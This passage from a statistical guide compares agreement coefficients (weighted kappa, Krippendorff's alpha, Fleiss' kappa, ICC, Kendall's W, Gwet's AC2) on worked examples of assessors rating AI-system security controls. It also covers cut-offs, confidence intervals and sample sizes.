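|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 65% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.548 | 0.678 |
| Linear kappa | 0.656 | 0.715 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.726 | 0.727 |

A control that both assessors score 2 adds nothing to the squared differences and, because both average close to 2, almost nothing to the spread of scores. Doubling the number of controls by adding ones like this halves both the observed and the expected disagreement, so their ratio barely changes.

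Warrens concludes that anyone who wants a single index for an ordinal scale should use linear weights. His argument is strongest when the question is whether two assessors would give the same level. If the question is whether ratings separate strong controls from weak ones, 20 identical 2s are uninformative, and it's less clear that a coefficient should be high for them. Security assessments often have pass marks, so linear weights seem the better default for them. However, *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) points out that both kinds of weights can behave badly on some data.

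### The number of levels

Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, examined how weighted kappa changes with the number of levels on a scale. Quadratic kappa tends to rise as levels are added, according to Warrens's summary of their work. The running example shows this on a small scale. Merging levels 0 and 1 into "low" and levels 3 and 4 into "high" leaves a three-level scale:

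| | Five levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 65% | 75% |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.548 | 0.624 |
| Linear kappa | 0.656 | 0.670 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.726 | 0.714 |

Both columns use the same assessors and judgements. Merging levels turned two one-level gaps into matches, which raised exact agreement and ordinary kappa, while quadratic kappa fell slightly. Quadratic kappas for AITBM's five levels and AIVSS's three levels are therefore not directly comparable, and a higher value for one wouldn't prove that its rubric is clearer.

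### Fixing the weights before the rating

For A and B, changing only the weights moves the coefficient from 0.548 to 0.726. Published data show similar differences. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients and physical therapists used a five-level scale, and the same ratings gave a linear kappa of 0.58 and a quadratic kappa of 0.74. Ansari reports a quadratic kappa of 0.74 and an unweighted kappa of 0.53 for seven mechanisms. Van Oest recalculates a three-category table from Cohen's 1960 paper and gets −0.09 without weights, 0.02 with linear weights and 0.13 with quadratic weights, so whether those raters did worse or better than chance depends on the weights.

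Quadratic weights usually give the higher kappa. Van Oest cites a comparison by Warrens of 20 tables from the literature, in which they did so in 19. He also notes that empirical studies use quadratic weights most often, usually with little or no justification, and that the freedom to choose weights is open to abuse.

Outsiders may distrust weights that an organisation devises for its own use. For example, Italy's research evaluation agency, ANVUR, compared bibliometric ratings of articles with peer reviewers' ratings in four merit classes. *Do they agree?* (2015) reports that kappa was 0.32 with linear weights and 0.38 with the agency's own weights, which the agency considered more appropriate. The agency may have had good reasons for preferring its own weights, but they also gave the higher kappa. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018), which reanalysed the exercise,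 calls the selection of weights "completely subjective".

The remedy is to choose the weights before anyone rates a control and to write down the reason. Van Oest advises basing the choice on how much harm disagreements do. He suggests linear weights when there is no clear argument for anything else, quadratic weights when only large gaps cause problems, and stricter weights when even a one-level gap is serious. One of his stricter options sets penalties equal to the square root of the gap, which gives 0.606 for A and B. Ansari did something similar, specifying quadratic weights in the instructions to the second rater, and also reported the lower unweighted figure.

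*Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both linear and quadratic kappa when some disagreements matter more than others. Researchers can still name one main coefficient in advance. Publishing the full table of paired ratings is better still, because readers can then apply any weights they like. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* warns against applying the same verbal bands, such as "substantial", to linear and quadratic values.

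### Checking for a severity difference

None of these coefficients shows whether one assessor is consistently stricter than the other. Suppose two other assessors, C and D, rate 20 controls. C rates five controls at each level from 1 to 4, and D rates every control one level lower. Exact agreement is zero, ordinary kappa is −0.23 and linear kappa is 0.33. Quadratic kappa is 0.71, almost the same as for A and B, who matched on 65% of their controls. Warrens cites an earlier warning by Graham and Jackson that quadratic kappa can be high when exact agreement is low.

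The simplest check for a steady gap between two assessors is to compare their average ratings, which differ by 0.05 for A and B (1.95 and 1.90) but by a full level for C and D. With quadratic weights, one can also calculate how much of the disagreement comes from this gap, because the average squared difference equals the squared difference between the means plus the variance of the differences. The gap accounts for 0.0025 of 0.75, or 0.3%, of the disagreement between A and B, and for all of the disagreement between C and D.

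A and B may differ in strictness even though their average ratings are close. The differences between their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.89, so the average difference over 20 controls has a standard error of 0.89/√20, or 0.20. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.37 to 0.47, so one assessor could be almost half a level more lenient than the other. Under AITBM's formula, with R equal to C, a difference of half a level on every control moves the final risk score by about one point out of ten.

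Counting the disagreements in each direction is a second check on whether one assessor is stricter, and one large gap can't dominate it. A and B disagreed on seven controls, which split three to four, as evenly as possible. If neither assessor were stricter, all seven disagreements would go the same way only once in 64 times, so that result would be fairly strong evidence that one is stricter. A split of six to one or more uneven would occur one time in eight, so it would be weak evidence. In Ansari's comparison, the second rater was one step more conservative in both disagreements, but two disagreements will go the same way half the time by chance.

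The two checks can give different impressions. One control, rated 4 by A and 1 by B, reverses the apparent direction of the severity difference. Without it, B's average is 0.11 higher than A's.

Two assessors can also have equal averages but use the scale differently, for example if one avoids 0 and 4 and the other uses both freely. The totals for each level show this difference. A and B could have matched on at most 18 controls, the sum of the smaller of their totals at each level (2 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 2), which gives a maximum kappa of 0.871. So only two of their seven mismatches were unavoidable given how often each assessor used each level. The other five arose because A and B gave the same levels to different controls, and correcting one assessor's general strictness wouldn't remove them.

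## Computing Krippendorff's alpha for panels and incomplete ratings

Cohen's kappa compares two assessors at a time. A panel of five has ten pairs, so it produces ten kappas and, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, no single summary. Gaps in the ratings are another difficulty. One assessor may have no access to the logs, and another may record "not enough evidence" for three of the controls. Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated in both situations. It comes from content analysis, in which several people sort texts into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives it the same form as weighted kappa:

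α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

The two coefficients use different pairs of ratings to compute D_o, the observed disagreement, and D_e, the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 0 if two ratings of the same control differ as much, on average, as two ratings picked at random from the whole data set, and negative if they differ more.

### Three assessors with gaps

Suppose assessors E, F and G rate four controls from 0 to 4, and three of the 12 ratings are missing:

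| | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Control 2 | 1 | 1 | missing |
| Control 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Control 4 | 0 | missing | missing |

The simplest distance for a first calculation is the squared difference between two ratings. Control 1 has three pairs of ratings, with squared differences of 0, 1 and 1, so its average is 2/3. Control 2 has one pair and an average of 0. The pairs for control 3 give 4, 0 and 4, an average of 8/3. Alpha weights each control by its number of ratings:

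D_o = (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 8/3) / 8 = 10/8 = 1.25.

Krippendorff reaches the same result by counting every pair in both directions and weighting each by 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of ratings for that unit. Without this weight, units with many ratings would dominate, because a control that five assessors rated has 20 ordered pairs and a control that two assessors rated has only two. The weighted totals are five and two, so each rating counts once.

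For the expected disagreement, alpha puts all the comparable ratings into one pool, regardless of who gave them. Here the pool is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. Eight ratings make 28 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 80, so D_e = 80/28 = 2.857. Then

α = 1 − 1.25/2.857 = 0.5625.

Control 4 is excluded from both the observed and the expected disagreement. Its single rating, a 0, can't be compared with another rating, so it provides no evidence about agreement. It also has to be left out of the pool, because including it would raise the expected disagreement to 3.89 and alpha to 0.68 without any additional agreement between E and the other assessors.

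Coding the missing ratings as 0 distorts alpha even more. Control 4 then appears to have perfect agreement among three assessors, and alpha rises to 0.79. Spreadsheets and import scripts sometimes fill empty cells with zeros, so it's worth checking how many ratings the software counted, which should be eight in this example.

### Gaps that depend on the disagreement

Alpha can be calculated from incomplete ratings, but it is trustworthy only if the missing ratings are unrelated to how much the assessors would have disagreed. If assessors skip the controls they find hardest to judge, the remaining ratings will probably show more agreement than a full set would have.

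Extra ratings can also distort alpha. Suppose a third assessor rates only the seven controls on which A and B differ in the running example, and gives the same rating as B each time. With squared differences, alpha rises from 0.733 for A and B alone to 0.766 with the seven new ratings, although A and B agree no better than before. The third assessor's ratings may help settle the dispute, but they don't belong in a measurement of independent agreement.

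Alpha isn't essential when two assessors have left only a few items unrated. *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data*, a chapter from a textbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, adapts kappa to this case. It calculates observed agreement from the units both raters rated, and each rater's distribution across categories from all the units that rater rated. In the chapter's example, two raters sort 11 units into three categories, but only eight units have both ratings. Without weights, so that every mismatch counts equally, the adapted kappa is 0.619 and alpha is 0.620, so the choice between them hardly matters in this example. With quadratic weights, the adapted kappa is 0.777.

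In a small panel study, one unit can change alpha substantially. Krippendorff's example has four observers, 12 units and five categories, with seven of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 when all mismatches count equally. The observers gave four different values for the sixth unit, which accounts for half of the observed disagreement, D_o. In *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper on a software package for the coefficient, Hughes (2021) recalculates alpha without this unit and gets 0.857. Deleting a control from a security assessment because it lowers alpha would be cheating, but listing how much each control contributes to D_o takes little effort and shows which ones to examine first.

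### Distances for ordered levels

Alpha can use several definitions of distance. The nominal distance is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how inconsistent language models are as judges, describes alpha with this distance as a chance-corrected proportion of exact agreement, similar to kappa. The interval distance is the squared difference used above, which assumes equally spaced levels. Krippendorff's ordinal distance depends only on the order of the levels and how often the assessors used each one.

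To find the ordinal distance between two levels, count all the pooled ratings from one level to the other, including both ends, subtract half of the ratings at the two ends, and square the result:

δ² = [n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k)/2]²,

where n_c is the number of times anyone gave level c. This has a simple interpretation. Line up all 40 ratings by A and B from lowest to highest, and give tied ratings their average position in the line. The distance between two levels is then the squared difference between their positions.

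| Level | Ratings by A and B together | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 38.5 |

For the control that A rated 4 and B rated 1, the count is 10 + 12 + 9 + 4 = 35, minus half of 10 + 4, which gives 28. The table gives the same number (38.5 − 10.5), and the penalty is 28² = 784. The seven disagreements have these penalties:

| Levels given | Controls | Penalty for each | Total |
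|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 121 | 242 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 110.25 | 220.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 42.25 | 42.25 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 784 | 784 |
| Sum | 7 | | 1,345 |

The observed disagreement is 1,345/20 = 67.25. The average penalty over all possible pairs of the 40 ratings is 257.92, so alpha is 1 − 67.25/257.92 = 0.739. Alpha is 0.558 with the nominal distance and 0.733 with the interval distance.

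Ordinal and interval alpha are close here because A and B used the middle levels most and the outer ones least, without large jumps in frequency between levels. They are further apart in Krippendorff's example with four observers, where ordinal alpha is 0.815 and interval alpha is 0.849. Nominal alpha in that example is 0.743.

Software may calculate "ordinal" alpha with a different distance formula from Krippendorff's. Hughes's package uses the plain squared difference, on the assumption that adjacent ranks are equally spaced. It would therefore give an ordinal alpha of 0.733 for A and B, where Krippendorff's formula gives 0.739. On Krippendorff's own data, it would give 0.849 instead of 0.815. A report should name the distance formula as well as the coefficient.

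Some evidence favours distances that take order into account. Antoine, Villaneau and Lefeuvre (2014) compared Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and alpha, with and without weights, on emotion, opinion and coreference annotation. On ordinal annotations, a weighted measure made the results less dependent on factors such as annotator bias and the number of categories, and they suggest that weighted alpha is the most reliable choice. Their annotators were labelling language, so the result may not fully apply to security ratings.

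Teams that use linear weights for kappa might want to do the same for alpha, using absolute differences between levels instead of squared ones. This gives an alpha of 0.664 for A and B. Hughes calls using absolute values "disastrous" because it biases alpha downwards. For normally distributed scores with an intraclass correlation of 0.75, alpha would be only about 0.50. But this is a bias only if the aim is to estimate the intraclass correlation. If the aim is to count the pass marks on which assessors disagree, 0.664 seems legitimate, as long as nobody compares it with alphas based on squared differences.

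### The objection to the ordinal distance

Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, objects that the ordinal distance has no straightforward interpretation, because the penalty for a disagreement depends partly on how often the assessors in the sample used each level. Gwet adds that this may increase the variance of alpha and makes its standard error harder to estimate.

With the original 20 controls in the running example, a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts 2.9 times as much as one between 3 and 4 (121 against 42.25). Adding 20 controls that both assessors rate 2 increases the number of 2s in the pool from 12 to 52 and raises this ratio to 23, even though the rubric and the harm from either mistake stay the same. Alpha falls only slightly, from 0.739 to 0.727, but it could change more with other data.

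Gwet proposes fixed penalties that depend only on the levels. The penalty for a disagreement is the number of pairs among the levels it spans, counting both ends. Levels 1 and 2 form one pair, levels 1 to 3 form three, levels 1 to 4 form six and all five levels form ten. Ratings that are one, two, three or four levels apart therefore have penalties of 1, 3, 6 and 10, and alpha for A and B is 0.711.

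One defence of Krippendorff's distance is that an ordinal scale doesn't supply distances, so they have to come from somewhere. Gwet's penalties assume that every one-level gap in the rubric is equal, which may be false. The pooled distance doesn't assume this, and renumbering the levels without changing their order doesn't affect it. Krippendorff's example includes an unused rank to show that it makes no difference. Under Gwet's penalties, adding an unused level between 3 and 4 would raise the penalty for a 3 and a 4 from 1 to 3.

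The better choice of distance depends on what the figure is for. The ordinal distance is reasonable for a single panel rating one set of controls. If a team wants to know whether its assessors agree better this year than last, fixed penalties are easier to defend, because ordinal penalties shift with the ratings. Calculating alpha both ways takes little time, and readers should see both results if they lead to different conclusions.

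### Pooled ratings and strict assessors

For two assessors with no missing ratings, nominal alpha is usually close to Cohen's kappa but not equivalent to it, although *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language annotation, describes the two as mathematically equivalent. For A and B, kappa is 0.548 and nominal alpha is 0.558. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each assessor's ratings separately, whereas alpha pools them. Pooling alone would give 0.546, the value of Scott's pi. Alpha also assumes the two ratings are drawn without replacement, and this small-sample correction raises the result to 0.558.

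Pooling matters more when one assessor is stricter. Assessor D rated every control exactly one level below C. Quadratic kappa for this pair is 0.714, while alpha with squared differences is 0.675. The observed disagreement is 1 in both calculations, so the difference comes from the expected disagreement, D_e. For kappa, D_e is the sum of the two variances and the squared difference between the means, which gives 1.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3.5. For alpha, only half of the last term counts, which gives 3.0, or 3.08 after the small-sample correction. Kappa penalises the difference in strictness less because it calculates D_e from each assessor's own distribution of ratings. Alpha pools the ratings and so treats the assessors as interchangeable, which is appropriate if a client could be assigned either C or D and would have to accept the result.

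### Fleiss' kappa

Fleiss' kappa also gives one figure for a whole panel. It averages the share of matching rating pairs across units, then corrects that average for chance agreement, which is estimated from the pooled distribution of ratings. The standard form requires the same number of ratings for every unit, but different people may supply them, so it suits an organisation that assigns three assessors to each control from a larger pool.

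Like unweighted kappa, it ignores the order of the levels. Ratings of 3, 3 and 2 have one matching pair out of three, and so do ratings of 3, 3 and 0. With complete data, Fleiss' kappa and nominal alpha are nearly the same coefficient:

α_nominal = κ_F + (1 − κ_F)/n,

where n is the total number of ratings. For A and B, this is 0.546 + 0.454/40 = 0.558. With missing ratings, the order can reverse. Gwet's adapted version of Fleiss' kappa gives 0.761 on Krippendorff's example, against 0.743 for alpha. The three units with any disagreement all had four ratings, and alpha gives such units more weight, so it counts 80.0% agreement where Gwet's version counts 81.8%.

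### Two forms of the intraclass correlation

Hughes shows that alpha with squared differences is an intraclass correlation. It belongs to the simplest model, in which a rating is the sum of an overall average, a unit effect and an error. Any difference in strictness between assessors goes into the error. The two other common forms use the fuller model from the planning stage, which has a separate assessor effect:

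consistency = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_res²)

absolute agreement = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_a² + σ_res²)

The first form is the single-assessor reliability from the planning stage. The second adds σ_a², the variance from differences in assessors' strictness, to the denominator. For A and B, σ_a² is set to zero, so both forms give 0.727. For C and D, σ_c² is 1.32, σ_a² is 0.50 and the residual is zero, because the gap between them is constant. Their consistency is 1.00 and their absolute agreement is 0.725.

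A published "ICC" without further details could be the consistency form or the absolute-agreement form. It could also describe the panel's average rather than a single assessor's ratings, which raises the figure further. The average version of the consistency form is better known as Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. A security assessment with pass marks needs the absolute-agreement form, calculated for a single assessor unless the client will always receive an average.

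*Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Data*, an earlier edition of Gwet's chapter, recommends intraclass correlations when ratings lie on a continuum or the possible values aren't known in advance. AITBM's two-decimal scores, such as 3.60, are close to this case. If the assessors use whole levels, those levels don't need to be treated as measurements.

### Kendall's W

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures whether assessors put the units in the same order. Each assessor's ratings become ranks, and the ranks of each unit are added up. If the assessors agree on the order, some units have very high totals and others very low ones. If they don't, the totals are all similar. For m assessors and N units without ties,

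W = 12S / [m²(N³ − N)],

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the rank totals and their average.

C and D have a W of 1, since a constant gap doesn't affect the ranks. A and B have a W of 0.863, after a correction for their many tied ratings. This isn't directly comparable with their alpha of 0.739, because alpha is zero at chance level, while random rankings by m assessors give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.50 for two assessors and 0.20 for five. Converting W to an average rank correlation, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), sets the chance level to zero and gives 0.726 for A and B.

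Kendall's W is a sensible choice if a panel has to rank six competing agents and the client will use only the order. It doesn't measure whether any of the six is secure enough. With 20 controls rated on five levels, most of the ranks are ties, and a rank statistic discards the meaning of each level, which the rubric was meant to define.

### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Gwet's coefficients use the familiar form (p_a − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_a is the observed agreement, but they estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha calculate it as if all the ratings had been given at random. Gwet argues that at most a small portion of them could have been. For AC1, which ignores the order of the levels, chance agreement is

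p_e = [1/(q − 1)] × Σ π_k(1 − π_k),

where q is the number of levels and π_k the share of ratings at level k. It reaches its maximum, 1/q, when the assessors use all levels equally often, and it falls as the ratings concentrate on one level. In kappa, concentration has the opposite effect. Whether Gwet's assumption is right matters most when nearly all ratings fall on the same level, and statisticians dispute it.

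A and B spread their ratings over all five levels, so AC1 is close to the other coefficients. With a chance agreement of 0.193, AC1 is 0.566, compared with 0.548 for kappa.

AC2 is the weighted version of AC1 for ordered levels. It gives partial credit for near misses and multiplies AC1's chance agreement by q times the average credit in the weight table. With quadratic weights, A and B have an observed agreement of 0.953. Chance agreement is 0.829 for kappa and 0.723 for AC2, so kappa is 0.726 and AC2 is 0.831. Both use the same ratings and weights, so the difference of 0.10 comes entirely from the chance model. With linear weights, AC2 falls to 0.733.

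Alpha, AC1 and AC2 all allow missing ratings. When estimating how often assessors use each level, AC1 and AC2 include units with a single rating, whereas alpha discards them.

The following table applies the coefficients to both pairs of assessors.

| Coefficient | Main assumption | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | All mismatches are equally bad | 0.546 | −0.280 |
| Alpha, nominal | All mismatches are equally bad | 0.558 | −0.248 |
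| AC1 | As above, with Gwet's chance model | 0.566 | −0.243 |
| Alpha, ordinal | Distance depends on how often assessors used the levels | 0.739 | 0.699 |
| Alpha, interval | Levels are equally spaced | 0.733 | 0.675 |
| AC2, quadratic | Equal spacing, with Gwet's chance model | 0.831 | 0.766 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Equal spacing; strictness counts as error | 0.727 | 0.725 |
| ICC, consistency | Equal spacing; strictness doesn't matter | 0.727 | 1.000 |
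| Kendall's W | Only the order of the controls matters | 0.863 | 1.000 |

Someone who chose the coefficient after the ratings were collected could report either almost perfect agreement for C and D or agreement worse than chance. The plan should therefore specify the coefficient as well as the weights.

### Choosing a coefficient

Stanford AIMS Lab compares Cohen's kappa, weighted kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha by number of raters, type of scale and missing data. Of these, only alpha covers every combination, which makes it a convenient default for panels. AC2 would also cover them all, but the comparison doesn't include it. Gwet's chapter has a flowchart with similar branches. It doesn't recommend a single coefficient, though Gwet acknowledges preferring AC2, his own coefficient.

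For security levels, the choice of coefficient depends mainly on whether every assessor rated every item and whether the client needs the levels themselves or only their order. The recommendations below keep weighted kappa for two assessors with complete ratings because linear weights fit pass marks well. AC2 can accompany any of the coefficients for ordered levels as a check on the chance model.

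| Assessors | Missing ratings | Scale or purpose | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | Yes or no, such as whether a control applies | Cohen's kappa |
| Two | None | Ordered levels | Weighted kappa, linear unless there is a reason for other weights |
| Two | Some | Ordered levels | Alpha with the ordinal distance |
| Three or more | None | Yes or no, or unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa or nominal alpha |
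| Three or more | None or some | Ordered levels | Alpha with the ordinal distance; fixed penalties for comparisons over time |
| Two or more | Some | Yes or no, or unordered categories | Nominal alpha |
| Two or more | None | Numerical scores with many possible values | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement |
| Two or more | Some | Numerical scores with many possible values | Alpha with the interval distance |
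| Three or more | None | Only the ranking will be used | Kendall's W |

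## Judging whether a coefficient is high enough

Whether a linear kappa of 0.656 for A and B is high enough depends on how the ratings will be used. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* calls the question of how large kappa should be difficult for this reason. Many researchers avoid the question by comparing their coefficient with a standard cut-off.

### Where the common cut-offs come from

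The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They wanted consistent wording for one worked example, in which two neurologists sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and didn't connect them to the harm a wrong diagnosis does.

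The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 48% of 69 from New Orleans. The paper's tables give unweighted kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, which both count as "fair". Patients might not call this agreement fair, since the neurologists disagreed on more than half of the cases in each group.

Krippendorff advises rejecting data with an alpha below 0.667 and, in most cases, accepting data with an alpha of 0.800 or more, according to *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti. Researchers usually treat values in between as good enough for tentative conclusions. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta trace the 0.8 to Krippendorff's 1980 remark that, in content analysis, correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is lower. The limit therefore has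 some basis in the risk of missing a correlation. For a team deciding whether an agent may read customers' e-mail, 0.800 is a convention too, because that team faces a different kind of error.

Other limits depend on how the ratings will be used. *Reliability of the PEDro scale*, a study of a checklist for clinical trials, takes an intraclass correlation of 0.70 as the minimum for judging groups of trials and 0.90 for judging a single trial. A lower minimum makes sense for groups because errors partly cancel in an average. If σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, a single rating has a standard error of σ√(1 − ICC), which is 0.55σ at 0.70 and 0.32σ at 0.90. For A and B, one rating of one control has a standard error of about 0.63 of a level, so the 95% margin is more than a full level either way. Their average over 20 controls has a standard error of only 0.14. Their ratings could therefore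 be reliable enough for an overall score but not for a decision about one control.

### The running example against the cut-offs

| Coefficient for A and B | Value | Landis and Koch's label | At least 0.667? | At least 0.800? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.548 | moderate | no | no |
| Linear kappa | 0.656 | substantial | no | no |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.726 | substantial | yes | no |
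| Alpha, ordinal | 0.739 | substantial | yes | no |
| AC2, quadratic | 0.831 | almost perfect | yes | yes |

All five values come from the same 40 ratings. Krippendorff meant his limits for alpha, and by his rule A and B support tentative conclusions. A team that applied the 0.667 limit to linear kappa would reject the ratings by 0.01, although the rating of one control can change kappa by far more than that. A cut-off therefore means little unless the plan names the coefficient and weights it applies to. Using the Landis and Koch labels in the last row is also a mistake, because they were written for kappa.

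Two assessors can also have a high coefficient when one is systematically stricter than the other. D is one level stricter than C on every control. Their alpha is 0.675 with squared differences, and their AITBM risk scores are 2.1 points apart (with equal weights and R equal to C). If D had been one level stricter on only half of the controls, alpha would be about 0.83, which is above 0.800, but the scores would still differ by 1.1 points. The scores of A and B differ by only 0.1 points, although their alpha (0.733) is lower than 0.83.

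Reidsma and Carletta found the same problem in a simulation of machine learning. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added errors of the kind human coders make, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items. Most random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even at low kappas. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and testing it against the same coder's labels overstated its performance. This could happen at kappas above 0.8 when the real pattern in the data was weak. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single threshold works in every case, and that researchers should look at the form of the disagreement. The same conclusion applies to security scores, although they aren't usually used to train a network.

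### Deriving a cut-off from the cost of error

Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, based their threshold for alpha on the error they could tolerate. Three experts watched a video of a person moving rubber blocks and timed each grasp and release, which gave 300 averaged times as a reference. The researchers then simulated 4,900 evaluators by adding different amounts of systematic and random error to these times. For each simulated evaluator, they calculated alpha against the reference and the percentage error in the result. They plotted error against alpha to find the largest error that could occur at each alpha, and used that curve to set a threshold far stricter than 0.8. Every member of a new group of trained evaluators had an alpha above 0.9, but one still failed to meet the threshold because of a relatively large error.

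A security team could do the same with AITBM levels and the final risk score. The reference ratings only have to be typical, so the team wouldn't need to know the true state of any control. The limit would depend on the range of simulated errors, though, and would be too lenient if the team left out consistent differences in severity between assessors.

For a pass mark, the calculation needs no simulation. Suppose a contract requires at least level 2 on every control, and the client accepts that a second assessor would reverse the verdict on one control in 20. For A and B, the disagreement expected by chance at this pass mark is 0.47, so the lowest acceptable kappa is

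1 − 0.05/0.47 = 0.89.

A and B disagree on three verdicts in 20, and their kappa of 0.681 is well below the minimum. If the contract required level 4 instead, the disagreement expected by chance would be only 0.18, and the same tolerance would give a minimum of 1 − 0.05/0.18 = 0.72. The same tolerance gives two quite different cut-offs because kappa also depends on how the ratings are spread. It seems simpler to limit the share of disputed verdicts and report kappa beside it.

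### Confidence intervals

Another set of 20 controls would have given a different coefficient. A simple large-sample formula for the standard error of unweighted kappa is

SE = √[p_o(1 − p_o)/n] / (1 − p_e),

where n is the number of controls. For A and B this is √(0.65 × 0.35/20)/0.775 = 0.138, and the 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.82. On Landis and Koch's scale, that covers everything from fair to almost perfect. The formula treats chance agreement as a known number, although it comes from the same 20 controls, so the interval is only approximate.

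The interval excludes zero, so A and B agree better than chance. But Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider that test irrelevant. Better-than-chance agreement does not justify relying on the ratings unless the remaining disagreement is also tolerable.

Weighted coefficients need another method of estimating the standard error. The jackknife leaves out one control at a time, recalculates the coefficient, and estimates the standard error from how much the 20 results vary. For linear kappa, the standard error is 0.136 and the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.92. For quadratic kappa, the standard error is 0.175, and about three-quarters of the variance comes from the control that A rated 4 and B rated 1. The interval would run from 0.38 to 1.07, although kappa cannot exceed 1.

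A percentile bootstrap interval avoids impossible values. A program draws 20 controls at random from the original 20, with replacement, keeping A's and B's ratings of each control together. It calculates the coefficient for this new set and repeats the process about 10,000 times. The interval is the range left after discarding the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. In the running example, the control that one assessor rated 4 and the other rated 1 is missing from 36% of the new sets, appears once in 38% and more than once in 26%, so the results for quadratic kappa spread widely.

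The bootstrap can't account for kinds of disagreement that are missing from the sample. If A and B had matched on all 20 controls, every resample would give a kappa of 1 and the interval would have no width. Yet 20 matches would be compatible, at the 95% level, with disagreement on up to 14% of such controls.

Hayes and Krippendorff use the bootstrap to estimate the probability that alpha is below a chosen minimum. In their example, five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-level scale, with some ratings missing. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The estimated probability that alpha was below the minimum was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80. For A and B's linear kappa, a normal approximation gives a 53% probability of being below 0.667 and an 85% probability of being below 0.800.

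Their procedure resamples pairs of judgements instead of whole articles. A single confusing article can spoil several of its pairs, so treating them as separate evidence probably makes the interval too narrow. Resampling whole units is therefore safer for a panel. With two assessors, each control has only one pair, so the two methods are equivalent. Panels that use Fleiss' kappa have another reason to bootstrap, because Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that the variance formula in SPSS and other packages is invalid for confidence intervals.

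Verbal labels can also account for uncertainty. *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* applies a method by Gwet that assigns a label only if there is 95% confidence that the coefficient is at that level or higher. By this standard, A and B's linear kappa drops from substantial to moderate, and their unweighted kappa drops from moderate to fair.

### How many controls

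The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of controls, so halving the interval takes four times as many. If exact agreement and chance agreement stayed at 0.65 and 0.225, unweighted kappa would have these margins:

| Controls | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 20 | ± 0.27 |
| 40 | ± 0.19 |
| 80 | ± 0.13 |
| 146 | ± 0.10 |
| 582 | ± 0.05 |

Researchers often choose a sample size to test agreement against a minimum rather than to achieve a given margin of error. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, needed 59 cases for 90% power in a test against a kappa of 0.50. ATLAS.ti's rule of thumb is that each code should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. With five equally common levels, that takes 125 controls, because two assessors would match on a given level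 by chance on one control in 25. A and B would average only 0.2 chance matches on level 4 across their 20 controls, so their data contain very little evidence about how well they recognise comprehensive protection.

AITBM has only 21 sub-metrics, so a margin of error of 0.10 would take about seven systems. Ratings of the same system are not fully independent, however, because one mistaken belief about it can affect several of them. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per system and ρ is the correlation between disagreements in the same system. With 21 ratings per system and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3. The 147 ratings from seven systems would then be worth about 49 independent ones, and the margin would be 0.17 instead of 0.10.

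What the bootstrap resamples should depend on the claim the team wants to make. For a claim about how well A and B agree on other systems, the program should draw whole systems, keeping each system's controls together. Drawing individual controls is reasonable when the claim concerns one system and the controls are a sample from a longer list. If the 20 controls are the entire list, 0.548 is simply the agreement between those two sets of ratings, and the team needs the interval only to generalise beyond them.

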